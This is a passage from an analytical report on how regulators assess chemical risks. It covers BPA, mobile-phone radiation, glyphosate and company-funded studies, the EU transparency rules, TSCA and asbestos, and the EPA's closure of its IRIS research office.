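EFSA reached a very different conclusion in 2023. The European Commission had asked it to take account of the CLARITY data, according to EFSA's opinion, *Re-evaluation of the risks to public health related to the presence of bisphenol A (BPA) in foodstuffs*. The tolerable daily intake is the amount that a person can consume every day for life without appreciable risk. In 2015 EFSA had lowered it to a temporary level of 4 micrograms per kilogram of body weight because of uncertainty about several possible effects, as *What Does CLARITY-BPA Mean for Canadians?*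 recounts. The 2023 opinion cut it to 0.2 nanograms per kilogram, a 20,000-fold reduction.

The new figure came from a mouse study of Th17 cells, immune cells that contribute to inflammation. EFSA's panel estimated the dose at which the proportion of these cells changed by 40%. The lower end of that estimate, converted to a human dose, was 8.2 nanograms per kilogram of body weight a day. The panel divided this by 10 for differences between people, by 2.5 for remaining differences between mice and people, and by 2 because other effects might occur at even lower doses. The result is about 0.16, which rounds to 0.2.

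Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment disagreed and proposed 200 nanograms, a thousand times higher. The table compares each limit with EFSA's 2015 estimates of adults' BPA intake from food, which were 129 nanograms per kilogram a day on average and 362 for high consumers.

| Tolerable intake, nanograms per kilogram a day | Average adult's diet | High consumer's diet |
|---|---|---|
| EFSA, 2015: 4,000 | 3% of the limit | 9% of the limit |
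| German institute, 2023: 200 | 65% of the limit | 1.8 times the limit |
| EFSA, 2023: 0.2 | 645 times the limit | 1,810 times the limit |

The European Medicines Agency also disagreed with EFSA, objecting that nobody had shown that the change in immune cells leads to disease. A reply in EFSA's defence, *European Medicines Agency Conflicts With the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) on Bisphenol A Regulation*, points out that the medicines agency cited CLARITY as evidence that BPA does not affect Th17 cells, although CLARITY never measured them. The reply also claims that the effects at CLARITY's lowest dose "fully support" EFSA's reduction.

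That claim goes too far. CLARITY's lowest dose was 12,500 times EFSA's new limit, and the control rats could get up to a thousand times the limit from their feed alone. Doses in rats and people are not directly comparable, but with a gap this large, CLARITY could not test whether EFSA's limit was right. The programme was designed around the doses in dispute when it began, and the European dispute later shifted to far lower doses.

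Despite the dissent, the European Commission acted on EFSA's opinion and in December 2024 adopted a ban on BPA in materials that touch food, including can linings and plastic bottles, with a few exceptions. The law gave manufacturers until 20 July 2026 to comply for most products and until January 2028 for some. Regulators outside Europe have kept their earlier view. *Determining a NOAEL for the consortium linking academic and regulatory insights on BPA toxicity (CLARITY-BPA) core study* (2025) reports that agencies in North America, Australia and Asia see no significant risk at current levels of exposure.

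### Evidence, methods or mandates

At first, the FDA and EFSA disagreed partly because they were working from different evidence. The FDA's 2018 statement relied on half of CLARITY, whereas EFSA could use both halves and the mouse study. But all of this evidence was public by 2023, and the agencies still disagreed.

The thousandfold gap between EFSA's limit and the German institute's is strong evidence that the methods of weighing the evidence matter more here than the bodies' mandates, which are very similar. Both bodies assess risks and leave decisions to others, and both had access to the same studies. To reach EFSA's figure, an assessor has to accept that a study outside the regulatory guidelines can determine the limit, and that a change in immune cells is a sign of harm even if no animal becomes ill.

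Mandates may still affect what happens after the assessment. The Commission could act on EFSA's figure without having to defend the science, while the FDA would have had to reverse its own judgement on uses it had long permitted. But the FDA's legal standard requires a reasonable certainty that a substance in food packaging is not harmful, and agencies on three continents share its conclusion, so the FDA could have reached that conclusion without being reluctant to admit a mistake.

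### Mobile-phone radiation

In 1999 the FDA asked the NTP to test the radio-frequency radiation that mobile phones emit, because so many people were exposed to it and there was little evidence on its long-term effects. The study took more than ten years and cost the NTP $30 million.

Researchers exposed the whole bodies of rats to signals like those of second- and third-generation phones for about nine hours a day, in ten-minute bursts, for up to two years. The lowest exposure was about the maximum that American rules allow for any part of a phone user's body, and the highest was four times that. At the highest exposure, 5 or 6 of every 90 male rats, depending on the type of signal, developed malignant tumours in the nerve tissue of the heart, compared with none of the 90 male controls.

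In its final reports of November 2018, the NTP called the heart tumours "clear evidence" that the radiation caused cancer in male rats. It found "some evidence" for tumours in their brains and adrenal glands, and its results for female rats and for mice were unclear. The draft had rated the evidence from the heart tumours only as "some evidence", but a panel of outside experts recommended the stronger wording. The exposed males lived longer than the controls, which was puzzling and meant that the controls had less time to develop tumours.

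The FDA rejected the "clear evidence" conclusion on the day the NTP published it, arguing that the rats had received high doses over their whole bodies for long periods, so the findings should not be applied to people using phones. The NTP also cautioned against directly comparing the rats' exposure with that of phone users. The dispute was partly about what the study showed in rats and partly about how much a regulator can learn from any rat study at these doses. It would have been better if the FDA had settled the second question before the NTP spent $30 million.

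The FDA does not approve phones before sale. The Federal Communications Commission sets the limits on their radiation and takes the FDA's advice on health. The commission kept its limits unchanged in 2019, and campaigners sued. In 2021 a federal appeals court accepted the commission's explanation on cancer, where the FDA had published its reasons for disagreeing with the NTP. The court rejected the explanation on other health effects, where the FDA had given little more than its conclusion. It ordered the commission to provide a better explanation but did not require it to change the limits.

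In 2024 the NTP said that it planned no further work on phone radiation. But in January 2026 the health department announced a new study, and the FDA removed web pages that had reassured the public about phones. Both actions followed a change in the department's political leadership, not a new result from the NTP.

Neither BPA nor phone radiation is an example of separately funded research persuading the FDA to change its position on safety. This doesn't show that such research is useless, because the FDA may have read the evidence correctly. Both products were also already on sale, and restricting an existing product may take stronger evidence than refusing a new one. Separate funding produced research on a scale that the FDA had not funded itself, but nobody had first got the FDA to commit to which results would change its position.

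## Pesticides: studies paid for by the applicant and the dispute over glyphosate

Public money paid for the American research on BPA and phone radiation, but the company that wants to sell a pesticide commissions most of its safety studies, and chooses and pays the laboratories. Regulators in Europe and the United States rely heavily on these studies. They provide more data than a public budget would usually buy, but they come from the party with the most to gain from approval. The longest dispute over this arrangement concerns glyphosate, the weedkiller that Monsanto began selling as Roundup in 1974.

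### From dossier to decision

The EU approves a pesticide's active substance, the chemical that kills the weed or insect, and each member state then authorises the products that contain it. A company seeking approval sends its dossier to the national authority of one member state, the rapporteur, which drafts an assessment. EFSA invites public comments on the draft, has experts from other member states review it, and adopts a conclusion. The Commission and national governments then decide whether to approve the substance, as they do with food additives.

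The law lists the tests the company must supply, including two-year cancer studies in rats. The company must also search the scientific literature and summarise the relevant papers, so it supplies the first account of other people's research as well as its own. Stefan Weber, who investigates plagiarism, and Helmut Burtscher, a biochemist at an environmental campaign group, examined the German authority's 2015 report on glyphosate for members of the European Parliament. They classed about half the text in the chapters on published health studies as plagiarised from the companies' application. The German authority replied that assessors normally adopt an applicant's text when they agree with it. Even if that is so, readers could not tell which judgements were the assessors' own.

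In the United States, the EPA's pesticide office specifies the tests, assesses the results and decides on approval under the Federal Insecticide, Fungicide, and Rodenticide Act. The American system therefore separates neither funding nor assessment from approval, while the EU separates only assessment. The EPA must review each pesticide every 15 years.

Both systems try to protect the studies with Good Laboratory Practice, a set of rules on record-keeping and inspection. EFSA (2024), describing a project to check compliance more thoroughly, explained that governments developed these rules to ensure that safety studies were of acceptable quality and integrity. The United States introduced its version after investigators found fabricated results at Industrial Bio-Test, a large commercial laboratory that had tested many pesticides, including glyphosate. The rules make it harder to invent data,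 but they don't ensure that a study addresses the right question.

### What the assessors concluded about glyphosate

In March 2015, the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, classified glyphosate as "probably carcinogenic to humans". Its working group found limited evidence of cancer in people, sufficient evidence in animals and strong evidence that glyphosate can damage DNA. That November, EFSA concluded that glyphosate was unlikely to pose a carcinogenic hazard. In its 2017 assessment, the EPA also found it "not likely" to cause cancer.

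EU governments struggled to act on EFSA's advice. In November 2017, after months without a qualified majority, 18 of the 28 voted to renew glyphosate's approval for five years, although the law allowed up to 15. For the next renewal, four countries shared the rapporteur's work. In July 2023, EFSA reported no critical areas of concern, but it listed data gaps and a high long-term risk to wild mammals from 12 of the 23 proposed uses. Governments again failed to reach a qualified majority for or against, and the Commission renewed the approval for ten years on its own authority.

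In June 2022, a federal appeals court set aside the health part of the EPA's interim decision on glyphosate because the agency had not followed its own guidelines on assessing cancer. The EPA withdrew the decision and began a new assessment. National Law Review's *EPA and HHS Announce New Scientific Partnership to Strengthen Glyphosate Review* (2026) reported that the EPA expected to publish the assessment by the end of 2026, while Neeley's *EPA, HHS partner on glyphosate study* (2026) gave early 2027. Glyphosate remained on sale throughout.

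### Hazard, evidence or institution

The usual explanation for the disagreement is that IARC assesses hazard (whether a substance can cause cancer at some dose), while regulators assess risk (how likely it is to do so at the doses people encounter). A joint panel of the World Health Organization and the UN's food agency found in 2016 that glyphosate was unlikely to cause cancer through the diet. That is compatible with IARC's classification, because food contains only small amounts of glyphosate.

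But EFSA also assessed hazard in 2015, as did the European Chemicals Agency when it declined to classify glyphosate as a carcinogen in 2017 and again in 2022. The European agencies and IARC disagree on whether glyphosate can cause cancer at all.

They also used different studies. IARC considers only publicly available evidence, whereas EFSA and the EPA had full company-owned reports. IARC also gave considerable weight to tests of finished weedkillers, which contain other ingredients, while the regulators concentrated on glyphosate itself.

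Even so, some of IARC's evidence came from the companies, including a 1983 Monsanto study that had become public through EPA documents. After pathologists re-examined the tissue, the numbers of male mice with kidney tumours were as follows.

| Dose | Mice with kidney tumours |
|---|---|
| None | 1 of 49 |
| Low | 0 of 49 |
| Middle | 1 of 50 |
| High | 3 of 50 |

If glyphosate had no effect, a difference at least this large between the high-dose group and the controls would occur by chance about 32% of the time. For a test of a rising trend across all four groups, the figure is about 3%. IARC emphasised the trend, while EFSA gave more weight to direct comparisons with the controls and to how often such tumours occur in untreated mice. The high dose was also extreme, at several grams per kilogram of body weight a day. Both agencies had the same company-funded data here, so they disagreed about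 statistics and the relevance of extreme doses.

The evidence from studies of people is similarly open to interpretation. Balter's *Does the most widely used herbicide on the planet cause human cancer?* attributes much of the ambiguity to the difficulty of such studies and to the industry's campaign against IARC's finding. The largest study, which was government-funded, followed more than 54,000 American pesticide users, most of them farmers. Its 2018 results showed no association between glyphosate and non-Hodgkin lymphoma, the cancer at the centre of the dispute. A 2019 analysis by another group combined an update from that study with five others and estimated a 41% higher risk among the most heavily exposed people. Companies paid for neither, so public funding evidently does not settle the matter.

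Differences in approval power don't explain the disagreement over glyphosate either. Unlike EFSA, the EPA makes the final decision on approval, yet both agencies reached much the same conclusion after reading many of the same company studies.

### Whether the funder affects the findings

The most detailed comparison for glyphosate is *How did the US EPA and IARC reach diametrically opposed conclusions on the genotoxicity of glyphosate-based herbicides?* (2019), by the agricultural economist Charles Benbrook. He counted laboratory tests for genetic damage, separating those companies commissioned for regulators from those published in journals.

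| Substance tested | Company tests showing damage | Published tests showing damage |
|---|---|---|
| Glyphosate alone | 1 of 52 (2%) | 35 of 52 (67%) |
| Finished weedkillers | 0 of 43 (0%) | 49 of 65 (75%) |

Differences this large are very unlikely to be due to chance, but they do not show how much the funding mattered. Company dossiers rely heavily on standard tests for mutations, many of them in bacteria. Academic researchers used a wider range of tests, including some for temporary DNA damage that cells can repair. Journals also prefer positive results, so negative academic tests may have gone unpublished. Benbrook himself had worked as a paid expert witness for people suing Monsanto. A better comparison would have laboratories with different funders run the same test at the same doses.

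Other evidence shows more directly that companies have withheld studies. In *Non-disclosure of developmental neurotoxicity studies obstructs the safety assessment of pesticides in the European Union* (2023), Axel Mie and Christina Rudén identified 35 studies that companies had submitted to the EPA on how pesticides affect the developing brain. The companies had not given nine of them (26%) to the European authorities. Mie and Rudén judged that seven of the nine had affected, or could have affected, European regulation. Their comparison avoids the main weakness of Benbrook's because it tracks the same studies across both regulators.

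A company can also submit a study and misread it. In 2018, Mie, Rudén and Philippe Grandjean reanalysed a company's study of the insecticide chlorpyrifos. They found that part of the brain was smaller in exposed rat pups even at the lowest dose, which the laboratory's conclusions had not mentioned. EFSA took the finding into account in 2019 when it concluded that it could not set a safe level of exposure, and the EU ended the approval in 2020. EFSA also had concerns about damage to DNA, but the case shows that giving outsiders a company's data can contribute to a change in a decision, even when the company paid for the experiment.

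### The retracted review

A 2000 review by Gary Williams, Robert Kroes and Ian Munro, which found no danger to human health, was one of the most-cited papers on glyphosate for 25 years. Litigation in 2017 revealed internal Monsanto emails suggesting that company employees had written parts of the review. California Insider's *Journal retracts paper often cited in saying Roundup ingredient glyphosate is safe* quotes a 2015 email in which an employee proposed "keeping the cost down by us doing the writing" while outside experts edited and signed. The employee added that Monsanto had handled the 2000 paper the same way.

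The journal retracted the paper in late 2025. U.S. Right to Know's *Landmark glyphosate safety study retracted for Monsanto ghostwriting, other ethics problems* reports that the journal's editor wrote that the review's conclusions on cancer relied solely on unpublished Monsanto studies and ignored other long-term studies available at the time. According to the retraction notice, quoted in Nestle (2026), Monsanto may also have paid the authors without disclosure, and nobody could tell how far the company had shaped their conclusions. Borgert, Abdollahi and colleagues argue in *Retraction of the landmark glyphosate safety publication by Williams, Kroes and Munro* that the journal should reverse its decision.

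Regulators have played down the paper's importance. An EPA spokesman told reporters that the agency had reviewed more than 6,000 studies and that its new assessment would not rely on the paper (The New Lede, *Citing “serious ethical concerns,” journal retracts key Monsanto Roundup safety study*, 2025). In response to the ghostwriting allegations in 2017, EFSA said that its experts had relied mainly on the original studies and that the review paper was one of about 700 references on toxicity to mammals.

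This defence is reasonable, because an assessor who has the original data doesn't need a summary, but those data were also largely Monsanto's. The retraction therefore removes a misleading sign of independent support without changing the main evidence. It probably matters more for doctors, journalists and smaller regulators, who had no access to the original data.

### What the lawsuits added

People with non-Hodgkin lymphoma sued Monsanto in American courts, arguing that it should have warned them, and their lawyers could demand internal documents that no regulator had asked for. About 200,000 people have made claims, according to WFTV's *Court approves $7.25 billion settlement with Bayer*, but juries have decided only a couple of dozen cases, with wins for both sides. Bayer, which bought Monsanto in 2018, agreed to pay $10.1–10.9 billion to settle an earlier group of more than 100,000 claims.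 The lawsuits also led Bayer to remove glyphosate from the Roundup it sells to American households, which the EPA had not required.

On 25 June 2026, the Supreme Court closed off much of this route. A Missouri jury had awarded $1.25 million to John Durnell, who had sprayed Roundup in his neighbourhood's parks for more than 20 years. The court ruled seven to two that federal law bars such claims when the EPA has approved a label without a cancer warning. Justice Jackson argued in dissent that adding a warning would not conflict with federal law, as KCUR's *U.S. Supreme Court backs Monsanto over Missouri man* (2026) reports.

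In October, Bayer won the first trial after the ruling, in which the plaintiffs could still allege defective design, negligence and fraud. On 20 November, a Missouri judge approved a further settlement of up to $7.25 billion. Bergeson & Campbell's *Court Approves Second Roundup® (Glyphosate) Settlement* (2026) puts the highest average payment at $165,000. Bayer denies that glyphosate causes cancer and had commercial reasons to limit its costs, so neither settlement establishes that it does.

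The ruling makes the EPA's assessment more important. If the agency errs because of a flaw in the company's studies, its approval of the label now also protects the company from juries that might have found the flaw.

### A public funder with its own critics

In September 2026, the EPA and the US health department agreed to cooperate on glyphosate research. The department's agencies, including NIEHS, will help identify gaps in the evidence, with a focus on finished weedkillers, farm workers and exposure through food. The EPA will still make the decision alone and choose how much weight to give the department's research. The agreement resembles the arrangement for BPA, and neither includes a commitment about which results would change the approving agency's decision.

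Two months later, NIEHS scientists released three draft papers that had not yet been peer reviewed. The scientists reported a positive association between glyphosate-based weedkillers and cancers of the blood and lymph system, and said that six experiments in mice and nine in rats supported the concern. They concluded that glyphosate "may be a human carcinogen", but added that the effects were generally small and that not every study had found them, according to Truthout's *New Research Bolsters Evidence That Glyphosate Herbicide Can Cause Cancer*.

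Health Nerd (2026) objects in *Glyphosate Still Probably Doesn’t Cause Cancer* that the papers contain no new data and that the existing studies show little sign of a link. He also points out that the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., campaigned against glyphosate for years before directing large sums to research on it. This weakens the assumption that a public funder has no stake in the answer, though it doesn't discredit the NIEHS scientists, whose cautious wording doesn't suggest they are campaigning. A politician who has promised voters action may want evidence of harm, just as a company that sells the product wants a clean result.

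### Europe's partial remedy

The dispute over glyphosate partly prompted the European Union's Transparency Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2019/1381 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), which has applied since March 2021. Under it, companies still commission and pay for studies but have less control over what others see.

Companies and the laboratories they hire must now notify EFSA of each study commissioned for an application before the work starts. If a company fails to do so, or notifies EFSA of a study and then leaves it out of the application, the authorities can refuse to consider the application unless the company has a good reason. When the company corrects the failure and applies again, it faces a six-month wait. These rules make it harder for a company to run the same test several times and submit only the most favorable result.

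EFSA also publishes the studies, apart from information it accepts as confidential, and consults the public on them. This lets outsiders do the kind of reanalysis that exposed the problem with chlorpyrifos, without first going to court to get the studies. In 2019, the EU's General Court ordered EFSA to release parts of the glyphosate studies it had withheld.

The rules have gaps. They cover studies that a company commissions to support a European application, so a company might not have to give notice of a study intended only for the EPA. Some of the nine missing brain studies might have fallen outside the rules for this reason. Laboratories outside the EU have to give notice only where an international agreement provides for it. The glyphosate companies submitted their latest dossier in 2020, before the rules applied, so the 2023 renewal was not a test of the rules.

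The regulation's most ambitious provision allows the Commission, in exceptional cases of serious controversy or conflicting results, to ask EFSA to commission a publicly funded verification study. This comes closest to funding separation, although the request has to come from the Commission, which also proposes the decision. There appears to be no published count of these requests. Glyphosate seems an obvious candidate, yet the Commission renewed its approval in 2023 without waiting for such a study.

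### Who should pay

The best argument for applicant funding is that the company expects to profit from its product, so taxpayers should not have to pay to establish that it is safe. Applicant funding also lets research expand with the number of applications. A public laboratory with a fixed budget would have to ration its studies, so products would either wait for testing or reach the market with less of it.

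This argument supports making the company pay for the studies, but not letting it choose the laboratory and write the summary. Suppose a public body commissioned $3 million of studies on each of roughly 400 approved active substances once every 15 years. The amount per substance would be a tenth of what CLARITY cost for BPA. The whole program would cost about $80 million a year, roughly as much as EFSA's entire budget in 2015, and a levy on pesticide makers could cover it. The public body could focus on the questions companies have least reason to ask, such as how finished products affect the people who spray them.

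Applicant funding removes the limit on research, but regulators still need enough staff to assess the studies. EFSA (2026) acknowledged "insufficient capacity" for pesticides both in its own offices and in the member states. The number of open pesticide questions at EFSA rose slightly in 2025, even though it had assigned more staff to them.

In December 2025, the Commission proposed letting many pesticide approvals run without an expiry date. Biteau (2026), a French member of parliament, asked EFSA about the consequences in a letter, *Omnibus X*. Unlimited approval would free assessors from routine renewals and let them concentrate on the most worrying substances. It would also remove the main occasion on which a company must pay for new studies of an old product. An authority that wanted such studies would first have to find a reason to reopen the case.

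## Industrial chemicals: the burden of proof and the EPA's research arm

A pesticide maker has to supply safety studies because regulators can refuse to approve its product. But American law long allowed companies to sell most other industrial chemicals without testing them, and the EPA needed some evidence of a risk before it could demand tests. The EPA also had a research office that assessed chemicals separately from the offices that wrote its rules, but the agency dismantled the research office in 2025.

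### Who has to supply the missing data

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 covers industrial chemicals but excludes products such as pesticides, food and drugs. To order tests on a chemical, the EPA usually had to show first that the chemical might be dangerous, which was difficult without test results. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in *Toxic Substances* (1990) that the EPA had complete test data for only six chemicals. GAO later reported that by 2006 the EPA had required tests on fewer than 200 of the 62,000 chemicals on the market when the agency began its reviews in 1979.

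The EPA made more progress with a voluntary programme, which sought data on about 2,800 chemicals that companies made or imported in amounts of at least a million pounds a year. Companies agreed to cover most of these chemicals but left out more than 200.

About 700 new chemicals also entered commerce each year. Companies had to notify the EPA about these chemicals but did not have to test them, and GAO found that they generally didn't. As in the model by Figueroa and colleagues, a firm that is allowed to sell by default has little to gain from looking for harm.

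The European Union reversed this default with REACH, its 2006 regulation on the registration, evaluation, authorisation and restriction of chemicals. A company that makes or imports at least one tonne of a substance a year must register data on it before selling it, and larger quantities require more data. GAO's *Chemical Regulation* contrasted the two systems in 2009 and noted that European law generally puts the burden of providing health data on companies.

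| | American act of 1976 | REACH |
|---|---|---|
| Who moves first | The EPA shows a possible risk, then orders tests | The company registers data, then sells |
| Substances covered by those data | Fewer than 200 by 2006 | About 21,500 by the last deadline for existing substances, in 2018 |
| Restrictions on existing substances | Five chemicals or groups by 2013 | About 70 entries, some for whole groups |

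These counts are not directly comparable. A REACH registration can rely on old studies or on results for a similar substance, and the European Chemicals Agency has often found required information missing when it examined registrations closely. Some of the European restrictions also date from before REACH. But the difference in the amount of data is too large for these problems to explain. REACH also requires companies that sell the same substance to share data, so they don't each have to repeat the same tests.

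Congress amended the American act in 2016, so the EPA can now order the tests it needs for a risk evaluation without first showing a risk. It must also make a formal finding on each new chemical before a company can manufacture it, as GAO's *New Chemicals Program* (2025) explains. That makes the regulation of new chemicals more like an approval system, although companies still don't have to submit a standard set of tests.

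For existing chemicals, the EPA must now decide, without considering cost, whether a risk is unreasonable, and only then choose restrictions. In May 2026, it found an unreasonable risk to workers from 15 uses of 1,2-dichloroethane, the main raw material for PVC plastic, according to National Law Review's *EPA Releases Final Risk Evaluation for 1,2-Dichloroethane* (2026). The law therefore separates assessing a risk from deciding how to respond, even when one office does both.

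The reform also gave the EPA more work than it could finish, which limits the value of making companies supply data. GAO reported in 2023 that the agency had missed most of its deadlines for existing chemicals. Between 2017 and 2022, it typically completed less than 10% of its reviews of new chemicals on time, partly because it struggled to recruit staff.

### Thirty-five years to ban asbestos

In 1989, after ten years of work, the EPA banned almost all products containing asbestos. It estimated that the ban would prevent 202 deaths, or 148 if it discounted future lives, and would cost $450–800 million. In 1991 the Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit overturned most of the ban in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA*.

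The 1976 act required the EPA to choose the least burdensome restriction that would give adequate protection. The court held that the agency had to work out the costs and benefits of the milder options before resorting to a ban. It also wanted more evidence on whether the substitutes for asbestos were safe. The court's criticism had some force, since the EPA's own figures implied a cost of at most about $5 million per life saved overall, but more than $70 million per life saved for asbestos shingles.

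The court found that the EPA lacked evidence about substitutes and milder rules, not evidence that asbestos causes cancer, so a separate funder of toxicity studies would not have saved the ban. The ruling also made future bans more expensive to prepare, which, by Stephenson's reasoning, gave the EPA less reason to investigate chemicals it was already unlikely to restrict. The EPA completed no comparable restriction on an existing chemical until 2019, after Congress had removed the "least burdensome" requirement.

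In March 2024 the EPA banned the remaining uses of chrysotile, the only type of asbestos that American companies still used, but gave some factories several years to comply. Under the next administration, the EPA asked the court to pause a lawsuit against the rule while the agency considered changes, which could have taken two and a half years. The EPA dropped that plan in July 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *EPA Backs Off Plan to Revamp Chrysotile Asbestos Phase Out Rule* (2025).

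On 19 November 2026, the same court that had rejected the 1989 ban dismissed every challenge to the new one. Chemical industry associations had argued that the rule was too strict, and unions and health groups that it was too weak. Engelhardt (2026), in *Texas Chemistry Council v. EPA*, ruled for the court that none of them had shown the injury needed to bring a case, so the court did not decide whether the rule is lawful. Gelman (2026), in *No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands*, calls the rule the first asbestos ban under the act to survive an appeal. The ban does not cover asbestos already in older buildings.

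That question matters because another panel of the court had struck down a similar rule two months earlier. The rule restricted methylene chloride, a solvent used in paint strippers, and its history shows how much an assessment of the same chemical can change. In 2020 the EPA judged 53 uses separately, assumed that workers wore protective equipment, and found that 47 uses posed an unreasonable risk. In 2022, under a new administration, it judged the chemical as a whole and dropped the assumption about equipment. The court held that the later approach exceeded the EPA's authority and that the rule lacked substantial evidence. National Law Review's *TSCA Upheaval* warns that the decision could disrupt the EPA's work as much as the 1991 ruling did.

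By then the EPA had already proposed abandoning the approach. Latham & Watkins' *Toxic Substances Control Act in Transition* (2026) describes a draft procedure that would let the agency leave out uses and exposures it thought unlikely to pose an unreasonable risk. The agency would have to do some assessment to decide what to leave out before the formal assessment begins, and the office that makes that decision also writes the restrictions.

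### The 1983 advice against a separate assessor

By 1980, some American politicians and companies wanted to take risk assessment away from the regulatory agencies. Representative William Wampler introduced a bill to create a council of 15 full-time scientists whose findings on disputed scientific questions would bind the agencies. The American Industrial Health Council, an industry group, preferred a part-time panel whose findings the agencies could reject if they had good evidence against them.

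Congress ordered a study of such proposals, and the FDA paid for it. The result was the National Research Council's *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983), often known as the Red Book. Its committee advised agencies to distinguish clearly between assessing a risk and deciding what to do about it, but it recommended no particular organisational structure and opposed moving assessment to a body completely outside the agencies.

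The chapter *Organizational Arrangements for Risk Assessment* compares four agencies. The committee found no sign that one structure produced better assessments than the others. The workplace safety agency had tried to separate the staff who assessed cancer risks from those who drafted its standards, but it was so short of people that some did both jobs. The FDA had set up a board of three independent scientists to consider the sweetener aspartame. After more than a year, the board advised against approval, but the FDA's commissioner rejected its reasoning.

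The committee's objections to separation were mainly practical. Assessors need to know which options the regulator is considering to estimate the exposure under each, and the regulator needs them to explain how uncertain their results are. Two bodies with different priorities can also delay decisions, and an agency that has all its assessments done elsewhere may lose the scientists it needs to understand them. These problems are likely to get worse as the bodies become more separate.

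Separation also does not remove policy from the science. When evidence is missing, assessors have to decide how cautious to be, for instance when they estimate the effect of a small dose from experiments with large ones. In *Recommendations*, the committee proposed making such choices visible through written assessments, common guidelines and review by independent scientists. The agency would have to discuss the reviewers' criticism publicly but would not be bound by it.

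The committee thought the basic problem was "the sparseness and uncertainty of the scientific knowledge", which reorganisation would not cure. This is an argument for more research, but it does not settle who should control the budget. The committee had set out to judge whether to separate assessment, not research funding.

The committee also had limited evidence for preferring existing structures. It studied mainly the 1970s, found few data and relied heavily on its members' experience. It decided not to examine other countries because their political systems were too different. Its failure to find a better structure is therefore only weak evidence that none exists.

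Later critics mostly argued that assessors were too far removed from the people who used or lived with their conclusions. In 1996 another Research Council committee argued in *Understanding Risk* that affected people should help frame the questions. In 2009 *Science and Decisions*, also from the Research Council, criticized assessments that took many years and did not help officials choose between options. It recommended setting out those options before the assessment started, while still preventing officials from dictating the result.

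### IRIS: thirty years inside the research office

The EPA's Office of Research and Development ran laboratories, funded outside scientists and, from 1996, housed the Integrated Risk Information System (IRIS). IRIS staff judged what harm a chemical could do and how the harm depended on the dose. The offices responsible for air, water, waste and chemicals generally estimated people's exposure, combined those estimates with the IRIS findings and wrote the rules. The EPA thus separated only part of the assessment from rule-writing, and did so within a single agency.

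According to *Future Development and Use of Risk Assessments*, a memorandum by the EPA's deputy administrator (Fotouhi, 2026), the agency created IRIS in 1985 so that its offices would stop using different toxicity figures for the same chemical. For the first decade, those offices wrote the summaries themselves. After the move, outside scientists reviewed the assessments and the public could comment. From 2004, the White House budget office coordinated a further review by other federal departments, some of which had their own polluted sites to clean up.

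IRIS was slow. The GAO reported in 2008 that the program had completed only four assessments in the previous two fiscal years, and that 48 of the 70 under way had already taken more than five years. In 2009 the EPA adopted a 13-step procedure intended to speed up the work, and the GAO put the agency's chemical assessments on its list of high-risk government operations. Chemical Processing counted 12 GAO recommendations on IRIS and the Toxic Substances Control Act in the years that followed. Such delays can leave people exposed to a harmful chemical, and they leave companies unsure what the rules will be.

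Critics also thought IRIS was too cautious. Fotouhi argues that its scientists made a cautious assumption at each step, so the final figure could be absurdly low. His main example is ethylene oxide, a gas that hospitals and manufacturers use to sterilise medical equipment. Critics said the IRIS value was at least 10,000 times lower than the level that occurs naturally in the human body.

The memorandum's own figures weaken this example. The memorandum identifies two disputed choices, the statistical model and the use of an upper estimate of risk, which together made the value up to five times lower. Reversing both would still leave the value about 2,000 times below the natural level, so most of the gap must have another cause. A comparison with the natural level also doesn't show whether additional exposure causes cancer.

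Fotouhi's complaints about organisation are more convincing. Staff in the rule-writing offices said they had little or no part in IRIS assessments. They then needed extra time to fit the results to the laws they apply, which sometimes delayed new standards. The 1983 committee had expected separation to cause these problems.

### What happened to the formaldehyde assessment

Formaldehyde is a gas that escapes from the glues in some building materials and furniture. IRIS published its assessment in August 2024, after 35 years of work, and concluded that inhaling formaldehyde causes cancer in people, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes EPA's Backtracking on Formaldehyde Risk*.

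Scientific disagreement explains only part of the delay. In 2011 a Research Council committee criticised an earlier draft for failing to explain clearly how the EPA had chosen and weighed the studies. The assessment was done in a separate office, but that did not stop the EPA's leadership from suspending it in 2018. The EPA restarted the work in 2021, and a National Academies review in 2023 supported the new draft's main conclusions.

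The IRIS assessment of formaldehyde influenced a decision at first. The EPA's chemicals office used two IRIS figures in its own December 2024 evaluation: a level in air that people could breathe for long periods without appreciable risk of effects other than cancer, and the additional cancer risk from each unit of exposure. The office found that formaldehyde posed an unreasonable risk, which obliged it to prepare restrictions.

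A year later, under a new administration, the office proposed to drop both figures and rely mainly on the level at which formaldehyde irritates the eyes, nose and throat. According to Mondaq's *EPA Draft Risk Calculation Of Formaldehyde Marks Potential Shift In Regulatory Priorities*, the office still finds an unreasonable risk overall. But the draft would allow workers higher exposure and no longer counts the long-term risk from some indoor uses. The public comment period closed in February 2026, when the draft was still under consideration.

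The EPA had some scientific support for the change. *EPA Seeks Public Comment On Updated Formaldehyde Risk Assessment Under TSCA* (Zaleski, 2026) reports that the agency cited two advisory committees that had questioned whether the IRIS figures met the act's scientific standards. California and other states replied that exposure too low to irritate anyone could still cause harm over many years. More research could help settle that dispute, but the EPA proposed changing the figures without waiting for it.

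### Closing the research office

In January 2025 more than 80 industry groups asked the EPA's new administrator, Lee Zeldin, to stop regulators from relying on IRIS. In July Zeldin announced that he would dismantle the whole research office, which went further than the groups had asked, according to Inside Climate News' *Dismantling of EPA's Scientific Research Arm Fulfills Key Chemical Industry Goal*. The EPA began moving the office's scientists to other offices in September. IRIS formally remained part of the research office until February 2026, according to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *Federal Environmental Justice Tracker*.

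Fotouhi's memorandum of 27 April 2026 made the rule-writing offices responsible for every stage of assessment, with support from a new Office of Applied Science and Environmental Solutions. The old IRIS assessments remain public, with a warning that their values are not necessarily suitable as legal limits. Fotouhi also told the offices to review past decisions that relied on those assessments.

The National Association of Manufacturers (NAM), which had complained that the EPA used IRIS to justify overly burdensome rules, welcomed the change. Thomas Burke, a former senior official in the research office, told Undark (2025) that it looked as if "the polluters won". The industry's interest makes the lack of a better test more serious, though it doesn't refute the industry's criticisms. The memorandum does not compare the accuracy of IRIS assessments with those by the rule-writing offices.

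Under the new arrangement, the air office and the chemicals office may again adopt different toxicity figures when they assess the same substance, which is the problem IRIS was meant to solve. Fotouhi considers some differences justified because each office applies a different law. The 1983 committee also accepted that agencies had different needs, but it wanted common guidelines and joint assessments where several agencies were about to regulate the same chemical.

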